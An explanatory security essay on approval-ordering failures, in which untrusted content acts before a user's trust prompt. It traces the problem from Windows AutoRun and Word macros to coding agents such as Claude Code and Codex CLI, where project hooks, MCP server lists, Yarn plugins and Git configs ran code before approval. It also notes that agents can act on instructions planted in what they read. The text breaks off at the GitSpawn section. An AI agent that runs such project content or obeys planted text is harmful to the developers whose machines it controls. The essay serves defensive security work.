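# When untrusted content runs before the approval step: ordering failures from autorun to AI agents

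## What an approval step is and what it means to run too early

Many programs have an approval step, where a person must give permission before unfamiliar files can do anything. Untrusted content is the files, text or settings awaiting that permission, which come from someone the user has not decided to trust. An ordering failure occurs when the content takes effect before the person answers, influences the question, or changes after the answer.

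Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, had such a failure in 2025. When a developer started it in a folder from a stranger, code from that folder could run before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. According to *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attack required only that the victim start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. The flaw has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111.

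A trust prompt is a question of this kind that a tool shows when someone first opens a project folder. The tool needs the user's answer because it cannot determine the answer itself. Microsoft (2021), explaining the trust prompt in its code editor VS Code, pointed out that the editor cannot determine whether code is malicious or where it came from. The user usually knows whether a folder came from a colleague or from a random person on the internet. If the tool runs anything before the user answers, it does so without that information.

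### What a coding agent loads before anyone types

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which an AI model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, notes that many of these agents work with little or no human confirmation of each action. Rashidi also distinguishes what an attacker can persuade the model to decide from what the surrounding program allows to happen on the machine, two problems that people often confuse. Even a well-behaved model offers no protection against the second problem if nothing limits its actions. The 2025 flaw is an example of the second problem, since NVD traces it to a bug in the startup dialog, which is ordinary program code.

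Much of what an agent does at startup depends on project configuration, the settings files stored inside a project. Teams keep settings there so that everyone who copies the project gets the same setup. The same convenience means that whoever supplies the project can write them. Two kinds of entry matter most here:

- A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically at a set moment. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists several dozen such moments for Claude Code, among them the start of a session and the points just before and after the agent uses a tool. A hook can sit in a settings file that travels with the project.
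- An MCP server is a helper program or service that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software. A project can list the servers it wants. In Claude Code these servers have an approval prompt of their own, separate from the trust prompt, according to Anthropic.

Projects can also contain instruction files, plain text that the agent loads into the model's context when a session begins. Mistral advises users of its coding agent, Vibe, to review a project's configuration as they would any other code, because server definitions and tool permissions can give access to outside services or local commands.

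There are good reasons to do some of this work early. Some projects need particular environment variables (named values that programs look up when they start), and Anthropic suggests loading them with a hook that runs at session start. A code editor can't analyse much of a program until it has identified the libraries the program uses. JetBrains' *Project security* describes how the IntelliJ IDEA editor normally opens a project. Once the user trusts the project, the editor initialises it, resolves its plugins and adds its dependencies, and importing the build can run the project's own build scripts. An agent needs a list of its tools before it can respond to a first request. Users who open a familiar project want all of this ready at once, so toolmakers are under steady pressure to start the work before the user has done anything, including answer an approval question.

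### Effects and inert reading

An approval step must hold back effects, meaning anything the content causes beyond being read as plain data. Effects include starting a program, sending a request, writing a file and changing a setting. Instructing a model is also an effect, since the model may act on what it reads. Inert reading is allowed before approval, because the tool has to open the folder to ask about it and the user may want to look at the files before deciding. Inert reading means reading content as data, with code that nobody can make run or fetch anything the content names.

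Theia IDE, a development environment, makes the same distinction. Users can browse and read an untrusted folder, and only the features that could run something on their behalf stay off.

In practice, the line between reading a file and running a program is hard to find, because many file formats can name a program. A settings file might have two entries, one for the width of an indent and one for the program that tidies up the code. A tool reads both entries the same way, but applying the first changes how text looks on the screen, while applying the second starts whatever program the file's author chose.

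The risk is greater when the tool runs another program that reads the project's files itself. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how Claude Code ran Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript libraries, to check its version number. Even for this seemingly harmless check, Yarn read the project's configuration, and code that the configuration pointed to could run before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that the company's own security scanner may also execute code while it looks for vulnerabilities, because it runs package managers such as Yarn to find out what a project depends on.

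Git, the program most developers use to record a project's history, has the same problem. Its settings can name programs that Git will start during ordinary queries about a project's state. NVD's *CVE-2026-45033 Detail* describes a flaw of this type in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. When the agent made routine Git queries inside a malicious project, programs chosen by an attacker could run without the user's knowledge or approval. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.0.43, according to a May 2026 advisory. JetBrains' Safe Mode, for projects the user has not trusted, turns off version control altogether, along with build import and startup tasks.

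So whether a file is inert depends on the code that reads it, and cannot be determined from the file or the purpose of the request. Two developer tools handle this differently. Google's agent, Gemini CLI, scans the folder before asking the user to trust it. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a discovery phase that lists the commands, MCP servers, hooks and overriding settings it finds. The trust prompt displays this list, with warnings beside dangerous entries. If the user declines, the agent ignores the project's settings and connects to no MCP servers. The feature is off by default. The code editor Zed is stricter and does not parse a project's settings until the user trusts the project.

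Google's design gives the user information to base a decision on, but it also exposes a parser to hostile files. That parser must read the files without running or applying anything in them, which probably means keeping it separate from the code that normally loads and applies settings. Less can go wrong in Zed's design before the user answers, but users have to read the files themselves. A scan like Google's seems the better choice where developers can keep the parser that simple.

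### Four conditions for a sound approval

It helps to treat a session as a sequence of events. Write x < y when event x happens before event y. Let e be an effect of untrusted content and a an approval, meaning a person's yes. Let content(e) be the exact content that e uses, and content(a) the exact content that the person approved. Finally, kind(e) is the sort of effect e is, and told(a) is the set of effects that the prompt told the person a yes would allow. A sound approval then meets four conditions:

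- **Precedence**: no effect comes before the approval. For every e there is an a such that a < e.
- **Independence**: the content cannot influence whether or how the tool asks. If s stands for the user's own settings, then ask(c, s) = ask(c′, s) for any two pieces of content c and c′ that the user has not yet approved.
- **Identity**: what runs is exactly what the person approved. content(e) = content(a).
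- **Scope**: the approval covers only what the prompt told the person it covers. kind(e) ∈ told(a).

Precedence, identity and scope must all hold for the same approval. For every execution e, there must be a single approval a that came earlier (a < e), covered the same content (content(e) = content(a)), and included that kind of execution in what the user was told (kind(e) ∈ told(a)). Otherwise, an approval given yesterday for a different project would satisfy precedence today.

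Google's trust prompt lists what the scan found, so its text varies with the content, and the independence equation fails if read literally. The reasonable interpretation is that ask() covers whether the question appears, what form it takes and what happens by default. The content may supply list items, which the tool displays as data under its own rules.

Here is a short session in which all four conditions hold:

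1. A developer opens a downloaded folder in a coding agent.
2. The agent reads the project configuration inertly and finds that it names a helper program.
3. The agent shows a trust prompt, which explains that a yes will start that program.
4. The developer says yes.
5. The agent starts the program.
6. The developer types a first request.

Precedence is broken when event 5 happens before event 4. The developer still sees the same prompt and may well say no, but the program has already run. The 2025 Claude Code flaw followed this order.

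Independence breaks if, at event 2, the agent applies a project setting that affects how much it should ask. Events 3 and 4 may then never happen. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) records a case in Claude Code, whose permission mode determines what it may do without asking. Claude Code chose this mode from settings files that included the project's own, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. A malicious project could therefore silently suppress the prompt. Precedence also fails, because the session contains no approval, but the fix is to correct how the agent decides whether to ask, since moving event 5 later would not help.

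The identity condition fails if somebody replaces the helper program between events 4 and 5. The developer approved first and nobody interfered with the prompt, but the program that starts is not the one the developer approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Identity is hard to maintain when a tool remembers the user's answers. Gemini CLI, for example, asks only once per folder and saves the choice, but the files in a working folder change all the time.

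Scope fails if the prompt at event 3 mentions only reading files and event 5 happens anyway. Claude Code's trust prompt once had roughly this defect. It asked whether the user trusted the files in the folder but, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), did not make clear that answering yes let the agent execute them without asking again. Anthropic later changed the wording.

### A check on every access can still come too late

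For half a century, the standard defence against unauthorised access to computers has been to check every access before allowing it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the day failed the second requirement because its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that confinement when the operating system was working on the program's behalf.

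Saltzer and Schroeder made the same demand in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Their principle of complete mediation requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. They applied it to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Both points apply to coding agents, which do a great deal during initialisation and often remember that the user trusted a folder. The paper's glossary also has a term close to "approval step". A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which allows human judgement about whether the access is needed.

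Read literally, though, complete mediation requires only that each access be checked, not that the check come first. MITRE's *CWE-696* gives the example of a circuit with a protected register that only one user may change. On each request, the circuit updates the register before working out whether the requester had permission, so every request is checked but the check never prevents a change. Swapping two lines of the design fixes the problem.

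Saltzer and Schroeder would surely have called this a violation, since they picture a guard at a door, who must examine visitors before they enter. The difference between a late check and an absent one matters to anyone reviewing a program, even if both can fairly be called missing. A reviewer who searches for a late check will find it, and a tester who clicks "no" will see the tool stop, so only someone who records what ran and when will notice the fault.

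MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws. Its entry CWE-696, "Incorrect Behavior Order", covers products that do related things in the wrong sequence. None of the seven narrower entries under CWE-696 is specifically about a person's approval. The closest to a late trust prompt is CWE-1280, which covers an access check that happens after the access. In the terms used above, a check that runs too late breaks precedence. Some of the other entries cover checks that run too early, which can break identity. For example, a program might confirm that a file's path starts in a permitted folder and only afterwards resolve the path to its final form, which can be outside that folder.

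CWE labels are a poor guide to how common ordering failures are. GitHub assigned CWE-696 to the Copilot CLI flaw but filed the 2025 Claude Code flaw under CWE-94, code injection. Neither label is wrong, since the first describes the sequence and the second describes what the attacker achieved, but a search for CWE-696 would miss the Claude Code flaw. Rashidi describes that flaw as a TOCTOU race, in which an action could outrun a check. This description fits only loosely, because in a TOCTOU flaw a valid check goes stale, whereas here the code could run before the user had given any answer.

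### Misleading prompts and inattentive users

Approval can also fail when the steps run in the right order. The prompt may misdescribe what a yes will do, or the person may say yes without reading it. One way to distinguish these failures from ordering failures is to consider a user who reads every prompt and answers carefully. A prompt that appears after the program has run, or never appears, gives even this user no protection. If the prompt is misleading, as with Claude Code's old wording, the user can still refuse but lacks the information to decide. That is a failure of scope, and fixing it requires better wording rather than a different sequence.

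If the prompt is accurate and appears in time, careful users are safe and only inattentive ones are exposed. Saltzer and Schroeder were addressing this problem when they called for interfaces so easy to use that people apply the protection routinely and correctly. The usual remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic lists "prompt fatigue mitigation" among Claude Code's protections, meaning lists of commands that need no further approval. It also recommends a sandbox (an enforced limit on the files, network and programs a process can reach), partly because it reduces the number of prompts. By November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code started by default in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, although a person still answers the trust prompt for a new folder. These remedies conflict with the obvious fix for an ordering failure, which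 is to ask the user before each effect. A tool that did this for everything it loads at startup would satisfy precedence, but it would soon train its users to click yes.

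## Autorun, document macros and project files that ran on opening

Older software had the same startup problem that coding agents have now. Windows used to start programs from a disk as soon as somebody inserted it, Word ran small programs stored inside documents, and code editors ran programs named in a project's files. The makers of all three eventually changed the order so that approval came first, and there are figures on what happened afterwards for Windows and Word.

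### Windows AutoRun

Microsoft designed AutoRun so that inserting a disk would start a program, such as the installer on a software CD. A small file on the disk named the program to run. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) distinguishes this from AutoPlay, a menu in which the user chooses what to do with the disk. The two overlapped because Windows also read this file when it built the AutoPlay menu, and added the commands it found to the menu.

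Code on a disk could therefore start in several ways, which the US government's computer emergency team listed in a January 2009 alert, US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly*. Sometimes the code ran as soon as the device was connected. This breaks precedence, because the user hasn't yet answered any prompt. Sometimes a program started when the user clicked the drive's icon to look at the contents. This breaks scope, because the user agreed only to look. In other cases, the user picked an AutoPlay menu option that had come from the disk. Here the user does answer a question, but whoever prepared the disk has written one of the possible answers.

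Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that appeared in November 2008, took advantage of the menu. *Confounded Conficker* (Tiu, 2009) describes how the worm's second version copied itself to removable drives and added an entry to the menu that AutoPlay would show on the next computer. The entry offered to open the folder and view its files, and it had the same icon as Windows Explorer, the program people use to browse folders. It looked almost identical to the genuine option, so a user who wanted only to see what was on the drive could easily start the worm. Microsoft's *Protect yourself from the Conficker Worm virus* directed customers to the small print, where the false option had no named publisher.

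Unlike Gemini CLI's trust prompt, AutoPlay let whoever wrote the untrusted content choose the wording and icon of an option, which it displayed next to Windows' own options.

Conficker spread mostly over networks, though, by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched in October 2008 and guessing weak passwords. It also spread on removable drives, which Tiu called one of the slowest ways to spread malware by that time. By 5 February 2009 there were infections at about 1.7 million internet addresses, but it's not clear from that total how many began with a USB stick.

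US-CERT found that the settings Microsoft recommended for turning off AutoRun did not fully work. Even with AutoRun turned off in the settings for every kind of drive, Windows could still run code when the user clicked a drive's icon. Microsoft corrected this in February 2009.

The larger change came in stages. Windows 7 stopped offering programs from USB drives in the AutoPlay menu, and its dialog made clearer when a program came from external media. A Microsoft advisory (2009), updated over the next two years, gives the dates for older versions. In August 2009 Microsoft released the same restriction for Windows XP and Vista, but users had to download it themselves. On 8 February 2011 it began offering the restriction through automatic updates, and two weeks later it changed the delivery so that most users did not have to do anything.

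After the update, a user who plugged in a USB drive with software on it had to open the folder, find the setup program and start it by hand, so the program ran only after they chose to run it.

Microsoft took this long partly because it didn't regard AutoRun as a flaw. In *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, Shostack (2011) explained that the company uses "vulnerability" for accidental behaviour, whereas AutoRun did what its designers intended and had real uses. Microsoft therefore labelled the 2011 change an "Important, non-security update". Hardware makers also objected. Jerry Bryant, a Microsoft manager, told The Register that the company had waited until the industry agreed it was time to release the change to everyone (*Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*, 2011).

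The update did not change how Windows handled CDs and DVDs. Shostack said Microsoft had seen no malware that used them this way, and thought such malware would spread poorly because people burn discs less often than they plug in USB drives. Some USB drives identify themselves to Windows as CD drives, and the update did not affect those either.

### How far infections fell, and how Microsoft counted them

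Microsoft's figures come from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which it distributes every month with Windows updates to remove selected kinds of malware. In 2011 the tool ran on more than 600 million computers a month. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) compared the rates for May 2011 with those for 2010. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reported the fall since January, the last month before the automatic update.

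| Comparison | Windows XP | Windows Vista | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 with 2010 rates | down 59% | down 74% | Microsoft |
| May 2011 with January 2011 | down 62% (Service Pack 3) | down 68% (Service Pack 1), down 82% (Service Pack 2) | Computerworld |

The headline figure of 82% therefore applies to one version of Vista. The Register reported a little more than 400,000 infections in May 2011, down from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010. That fall of roughly 78% includes eight months before the automatic update, so the comparison with January is a better guide to the update's effect.

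These figures count computers infected with malware families that use AutoRun as one of their methods, whichever method infected them. Shostack said it was probably impossible to get good data on how many attacks succeed by misusing AutoRun. In *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 11*, Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011) instead divided each family's detections equally among its known methods. For example, they would split a hundred Conficker detections into 25 each for a software flaw, guessed passwords, AutoRun on USB drives and AutoRun on network drives. By that rule, AutoRun accounted for 43% of the detections they analysed from the first half of 2011, and software flaws for about 6%. Equal shares probably overstate AutoRun's part in spreading Conficker, at least, since Tiu thought removable drives were a slow route for it.

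The fall in infections doesn't depend on the equal-shares rule. The update is the most likely cause because infections dropped almost immediately after it went out, but there was no comparison group, and something else could have reduced the same malware families at the same time. Attempts to infect computers that already had protection also dropped, which Holly Stewart of Microsoft compared to a reduction in second-hand smoke. Bryant's explanation was that fewer infected machines were spreading the malware.

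The restriction was available as an optional release from August 2009, yet infections peaked ten months later. Microsoft then put it into the regular update service, and more than 500 million computers had since installed it by the time Faulhaber and colleagues wrote.

### The 2010 shortcut flaw

While Microsoft was still deciding what to do about AutoRun on older systems, another way to run code automatically came to light. A Windows shortcut is a small file that points to a program or document and has its own icon. In August 2010, Microsoft (2010) fixed CVE-2010-2568, a flaw that let a malicious shortcut run code when Windows displayed its icon. Users didn't have to click the shortcut, only open the folder that contained it. Stuxnet, which damaged equipment in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, was the first malware known to use the flaw.

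Turning AutoPlay off helped very little. According to Microsoft, a user with AutoPlay disabled would have to open the removable disk manually before the attacker's code could run, but most people who plug in a disk do that anyway. Opening the folder was also the safe option in the AutoRun advice. Someone who ran no programs from the disk and only looked at the list of files could still trigger the attacker's code.

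Windows could run a program just by drawing a shortcut's icon, because the code that fetched the icon could load a program that the shortcut named. Microsoft's fix checked the icon reference properly before using it. For people who could not install the fix immediately, the company offered a cruder workaround that stopped Windows from loading shortcut icons and left most shortcuts as identical white squares.

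SecurityWeek (2015) reported that researchers had found a way around the 2010 fix, so Windows had remained open to the same kind of attack for more than four years. Microsoft issued a second fix in March 2015, although it maintained that the original had been comprehensive. HP's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, pointed out that the older, cruder workaround had been effective all along. A check has to anticipate every bad reference, which isn't necessary if the program never follows the reference. But the workaround left the desktop full of white squares, so it is easy to see why Microsoft didn't make it the default.

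Other malware soon began exploiting the flaw. Faulhaber and colleagues found that many of these families had previously used AutoRun or ordinary malicious shortcuts, and that detections rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011. AutoRun had just stopped working on USB drives for most people, so part of the rise may have come from attackers switching methods. The size of the rise is uncertain because the same computer reported the flaw eight times on average. Kaspersky's *Era of exploits* found that a quarter of the users who encountered any exploit in 2016 encountered this one, six years after the first fix.

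### Document macros, from Concept to the warning bar

A macro is a small program inside a document that automates a repeated task, such as filling in a form letter. In the mid-1990s, Word could run certain macros as soon as somebody opened the document. Concept, a virus that appeared in 1995, spread this way. When a user opened an infected document, the virus copied itself into the template that Word uses for other documents, and from there into files the user saved later. Word displayed no prompt at any point. Concept did little damage, but it spread widely because people exchanged documents far more often than programs. Microsoft accidentally shipped the virus on a CD.

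Microsoft responded with a warning in Word 97 that told users a document contained macros and let them choose, before it opened, whether to enable them. This satisfied precedence, which requires only that users be asked before the content takes effect.

The Melissa virus showed in March 1999 how little a macro prompt could achieve. It arrived as a Word document attached to an email, usually from someone the recipient knew. If the user allowed macros, it emailed itself to the first fifty entries in the address book. It also lowered Word's macro security so that Word would run macros in later documents without asking. Allowing macros once therefore broke independence for every document the user opened afterwards.

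Later versions of Office had safer defaults and less abrupt warnings. Office 2007 opened documents with macros off and asked whether to enable them in a bar above the text. Office 2010 added Protected View, a sandboxed read-only mode for files from risky places. Office recognises these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows stores with a file when a browser or email program saves it from the internet. Protected View comes close to inert reading, since the user can look at the document while its macros stay off. But both Protected View and the macro warning had a button to proceed, so a user could run a stranger's macro with two clicks.

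For a while this hardly mattered. Faulhaber and colleagues attributed only 0.3% of detections in the first half of 2011 to Office macros, all from a single family of malware. Macros came back in the middle of the decade, when criminals began sending documents that persuaded readers to press the buttons. Sophos' *That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* describes how such a document would typically show which button to press, often with an arrow, and give a believable reason for pressing it. The stated reason might be that the contents would appear only after the reader enabled editing.

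### The 2022 change from warning to blocking

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* shows the new banner, which says that Microsoft has blocked the macros because the source of the file is untrusted. The banner has a button that leads to an article about the risk, instead of one that enables the macros. Someone who needs the macro can still run it, but has to leave the document and either remove the mark in the file's properties or use another approved route.

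Sophos' *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes that administrators could already impose the same block on a company's computers, but that it was off by default. Microsoft turned it on by default in 2022, so it now applies unless somebody turns it off.

In early July 2022 Microsoft withdrew the change, and a company representative wrote, "Based on feedback, we're rolling back this change." Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported that the blocking would resume on 27 July. Many businesses depend on legitimate spreadsheets with macros that colleagues receive by email or download, and a default strong enough to stop attackers also blocks the macros in those spreadsheets.

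Attackers had already begun to move away from macros. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the security company Proofpoint, found that the use of macros in the malicious email campaigns the company tracks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. That figure covers both VBA macros, the usual kind, and an older Excel type for which Microsoft had announced a separate block in October 2021. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reported a fall from just under 70 campaigns in October to just over 21 in June.

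The study ended a month before Microsoft's final restart, so the fall can't have resulted from a block that was in force everywhere. Proofpoint attributed it to the announcements. That's plausible, since professional criminals plan ahead and had several months' notice, but it means the figure measures what attackers chose to send, not how many people avoided an infection, which the AutoRun figures are meant to measure.

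Attackers mostly sent containers and shortcuts instead. Information Security Buzz, summarising the same study, reported that the use of ISO files, which hold a copy of a whole disk, rose by over 150%, and the use of Windows shortcut files by 1,675%. A percentage that large usually means there were few to begin with. Attackers favoured containers because of a gap in the Mark of the Web. Windows marked the downloaded disk image but, at that time, not the files inside it, so Office did not block their macros. Microsoft closed this gap in November 2022.

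Sophos saw a similar change in its own data. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey reported fewer detections of popular Office formats alongside attacks that used archives and disk images, including some obscure old formats. The block clearly made macros less useful to attackers, but none of these figures measures how much it reduced the total number of successful attacks.

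### Why a changed default did more than a warning

The macro warning met the precedence condition from 1997 onwards, but attackers still found macros worth using for years because they could influence the user's decision. The document was on the screen while the user was deciding, and whoever wrote it could fill the page with reasons to click, while Microsoft's warning was one short message.

Habit also helped the attackers. An accountant who opens a dozen genuine spreadsheets a week sees the same warning bar on each and learns that clicking it makes the spreadsheet work. Nothing bad happens, so the next click takes less thought. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, said history had shown that users will click on any warning dialog.

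Even a good warning leaves an attacker with many victims. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 documents and one recipient in fifty enables the macros, infecting 200 computers. If Microsoft improves the wording and half of those people refuse, the criminal still infects 100, and can make up the difference by sending twice as many emails. Blocking macros by default protects people who never think about the warning. It also removes the button for enabling macros from the document's window, so an attacker must talk the victim through a longer and less familiar procedure.

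Turning a feature off by default takes it away from people who need it, which is why Microsoft published a tool to restore AutoRun and paused the macro block for several weeks. The default also covers only the path its maker thought of, as the shift to disk images showed. Still, the histories of AutoRun and macros are a fairly strong reason to ship a feature turned off when few people need it for content from strangers.

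### Developer tools before the agents

Programming tools had similar problems, though these usually affected fewer people and there is less data on them. Text editors were among the earliest examples. Vim can read settings from a line inside the file it opens. It limits what such lines may do, but researchers have repeatedly found ways past the limits. In 2019 a flaw (CVE-2019-12735) allowed a malicious text file to run commands when somebody opened it. Vim's developers fixed the flaw, and some Linux distributions disable the whole feature. Emacs, another text editor, applies settings marked as safe and prompts the user about the rest.

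direnv, a tool that loads a project's environment variables when a developer enters its folder in a terminal, has a stricter arrangement. The file that holds the variables is really a script, so loading it means running it. direnv refuses until the developer explicitly allows that file. It then records a fingerprint computed from the file's location and contents, and if anything in the file changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and direnv asks again. This protects identity as well as precedence, an idea that also matters for agents that remember approvals. The protection has an edge, because the approved script can load other scripts that the fingerprint does not cover.

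Git instead checks who owns the folder. Until April 2022, somebody on a shared computer could put Git settings in a folder above another user's working folder, and Git would run programs listed in them. Many developers have a terminal prompt that constantly runs Git to show the current branch, so moving into the wrong folder could be enough to start those programs. The fix for this flaw (CVE-2022-24765) made Git refuse to work in a folder that belongs to another account unless the user has listed it as an exception. The check disrupted people who had good reasons to work in such folders, and within days Git's maintainers added a way to exempt every folder at once.

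File ownership is a poor substitute for trust in the cases most relevant here. If a developer downloads and unpacks an archive from a stranger, the files belong to the developer, so Git's ownership check passes even though the developer knows nothing about whoever wrote the settings.

Package managers such as Yarn can run code from libraries the user never chose. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, long allowed each library to run a script during installation. The user had agreed to an installation, but a typical project pulls in hundreds of other libraries, and any of them could run such a script. In September 2025 a worm spread through npm packages this way and stole developers' credentials.

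Some alternatives to npm now restrict these scripts by default, including the package manager pnpm and Bun, a newer JavaScript toolkit. Since version 10, released in January 2025, pnpm has run a library's install script only if the project lists that library as allowed. Restricting install scripts helps because they run immediately on the developer's machine, even if the program never uses the library. If the program does use the library, the library's code will often run anyway. A more serious limit is that the list of allowed libraries is usually stored in the project itself, so the restriction protects developers from the libraries in a project they trust but does much less for someone who has received the whole project from a stranger.

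### VS Code's trust prompt and its early bypass

Code editors eventually combined many such decisions into one. VS Code 1.57, released in June 2021, introduced a prompt that asks users whether they trust a project, as part of a feature called Workspace Trust. Until they say yes, the editor stays in a restricted mode where they can read and edit files, but automated tasks, debugging, some project settings and many extensions are disabled or limited.

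The new prompt also had an ordering failure. VS Code ran Git when it opened a folder, before the user had answered the prompt, and the folder's Git settings could name a program to run. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2021-43891, in version 1.63.1 that December. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) describes the fix as performing no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) likewise describes the flaw as a bypass of the trust dialog. VS Code therefore had a bypass for about six months after it introduced the prompt, although some commentary on coding agents holds it up as the editor that never had one.

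Workspace Trust was built to stop code from running too early, and its designers had checked tasks, debugging and extensions for dangerous features. This careful team still missed the danger in showing which files have changed, which seems only to display information, much as drawing an icon does.

JetBrains, whose editors also ask whether to trust a project, fixed a similar flaw, but sources disagree on its CVE number. The Hacker News gives CVE-2022-24346 and says the flaw affected versions before 2021.3.1, while paddo gives CVE-2022-24345.

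In March 2022 the researcher Justin Steven published an account of how Git's settings could run programs in this way. According to paddo, Steven listed VS Code, JetBrains' editors, Atom, Visual Studio and terminal prompts that show a branch name among the software that ran Git on opening a folder. The problem was therefore public well before coding agents became common, but several of them had the same flaw in 2025 and 2026.

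### Where the comparison with agents stops

The most durable fixes in these cases delayed a risky action or removed it. VS Code doesn't run Git before the user answers the trust prompt, so it doesn't need to detect dangerous Git settings by then. Windows no longer offers to run programs from USB drives, which avoids having to work out which ones are safe. By contrast, Microsoft tried to filter out unsafe shortcut icons, and had to repair the filter five years later. Developers of AI agents can likewise delay or remove anything an agent starts before the trust prompt, including hooks, MCP servers and Git.

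Disabling the dangerous feature is harder once a coding agent begins to work. Microsoft could remove AutoRun from USB drives because people could still copy their files, and it could block macros because most documents are readable without them. In both cases, the dangerous feature was separate from what most people wanted. A coding agent is useful because it reads a project and acts on what it finds, so a developer who turned off everything that might respond to the project's contents would have little reason to use it.

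Protected View also relies on a person reading the document. A person can safely read a malicious document with its macros off, unless they follow its advice and enable the macros. An agent that reads the same text may follow the advice itself. A restricted mode for an agent therefore has to limit what the model can do after reading, as well as what the surrounding program runs.

Agents also differ in when untrusted content arrives. Inserting a disk or opening a document is a single event, so the software maker knows when to ask for approval. An agent may receive new untrusted content an hour into a session, when it downloads a library or opens a web page, long after the developer answered the trust prompt.

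## Project code that runs while a coding agent starts up

A coding agent can receive untrusted content at any point in a session, but many of the published flaws occur after a developer starts the agent in a folder and before the trust prompt appears. During that time the agent collects information for its first answer, such as where the project begins, what has changed in it and which tools the machine has. Some ways of collecting this information can run a program that the project's author chose.

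### The startup sequence

A command-line agent typically goes through the six steps below, though the details differ between agents and the order can change between versions. The table lists the steps in the unsafe order, with the trust prompt last.

| Step | What the project controls | Can the step start a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the project's top folder | How its folders nest and where the marker files sit | Not if the agent looks for the files itself, but yes if it asks Git |
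| Ask Git for the project's state | Git's settings for the project, if they came with the folder | Yes: Git, and any program those settings name |
| Check which tools the machine has | The tools' settings and plugins | Yes: each tool, and any plugins it loads |
| Load settings | The project's own settings files | Not while reading them, but applying some of them does |
| Start helpers | The list of helpers | Yes, this is the purpose of the step |
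| Show the trust prompt | The folder's name and any items the prompt lists | No |

The agent uses the location of the project's top folder to decide which settings files to read next. Subfolders can contain other Git repositories with their own settings, so an agent that handles the top folder safely may still start a program because of settings in one of those repositories.

Agents query Git for the current branch and the changed files to give the model this information at the start of the conversation. They run these queries in the background, where the developer doesn't see them.

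To check for a tool, an agent usually runs it to get its version number. It finds the tool by searching a list of folders for a program with the right name. If that list includes the current folder, the project can supply the program. In November 2026 Anthropic changed how Claude Code on Windows finds the programs it starts itself, such as Git, so that the search skips any folder whose location depends on the current one.

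Most helpers are MCP servers. An agent contacts a remote MCP server over the network. Datadog Security Labs explains that a local one is a process that the agent starts on the developer's machine. If the project supplies the list of local servers, the agent starts them by running whatever the project's author wrote in that list.

### Flaws from 2025 at each step

According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-59041*, Claude Code used to insert the user's email address from Git's settings into a command that it ran at startup. A malicious value in place of the address could therefore run code before the user accepted the trust prompt. Git only returned the stored text, which Claude Code should have treated as untrusted content. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.105.

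The Yarn flaw, CVE-2025-65099, occurs in the step that checks for tools. Newer versions of Yarn load a project's plugins before doing anything else, even printing a version number. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 1.0.39.

In October 2025, NVD noted that users with automatic updates had received the fix for CVE-2025-59536, the bug in the startup dialog.

Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, found two kinds of project setting that could also start a program before the prompt. One was a hook, and the other named a script that Claude Code ran at startup to get the key for Anthropic's paid service. Because project settings override the user's own, a stranger's folder could substitute its own script. Anthropic had fixed both by version 2.0.71 in December 2025.

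OpenAI's agent, Codex CLI, had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-61260) in how it started MCP servers. A project could make Codex load configuration from the project folder, and Codex then started the servers listed there without asking for confirmation. The security company Check Point reported the flaw in August 2025. OpenAI fixed it later that month, in version 0.23.0, by preventing projects from choosing Codex's configuration folder. A year later, Anthropic similarly stopped a project's settings from moving the folder where Claude Code keeps its configuration.

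In all these cases except the one involving Git's email setting, an ordinary copy of the project includes the dangerous files. A developer who downloads a public project with Git receives its Yarn plugins and agent settings along with the source code.

### GitSpawn: eight findings in seven agents

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven command-line agents under the name GitSpawn. All eight came from the way the agents call Git.

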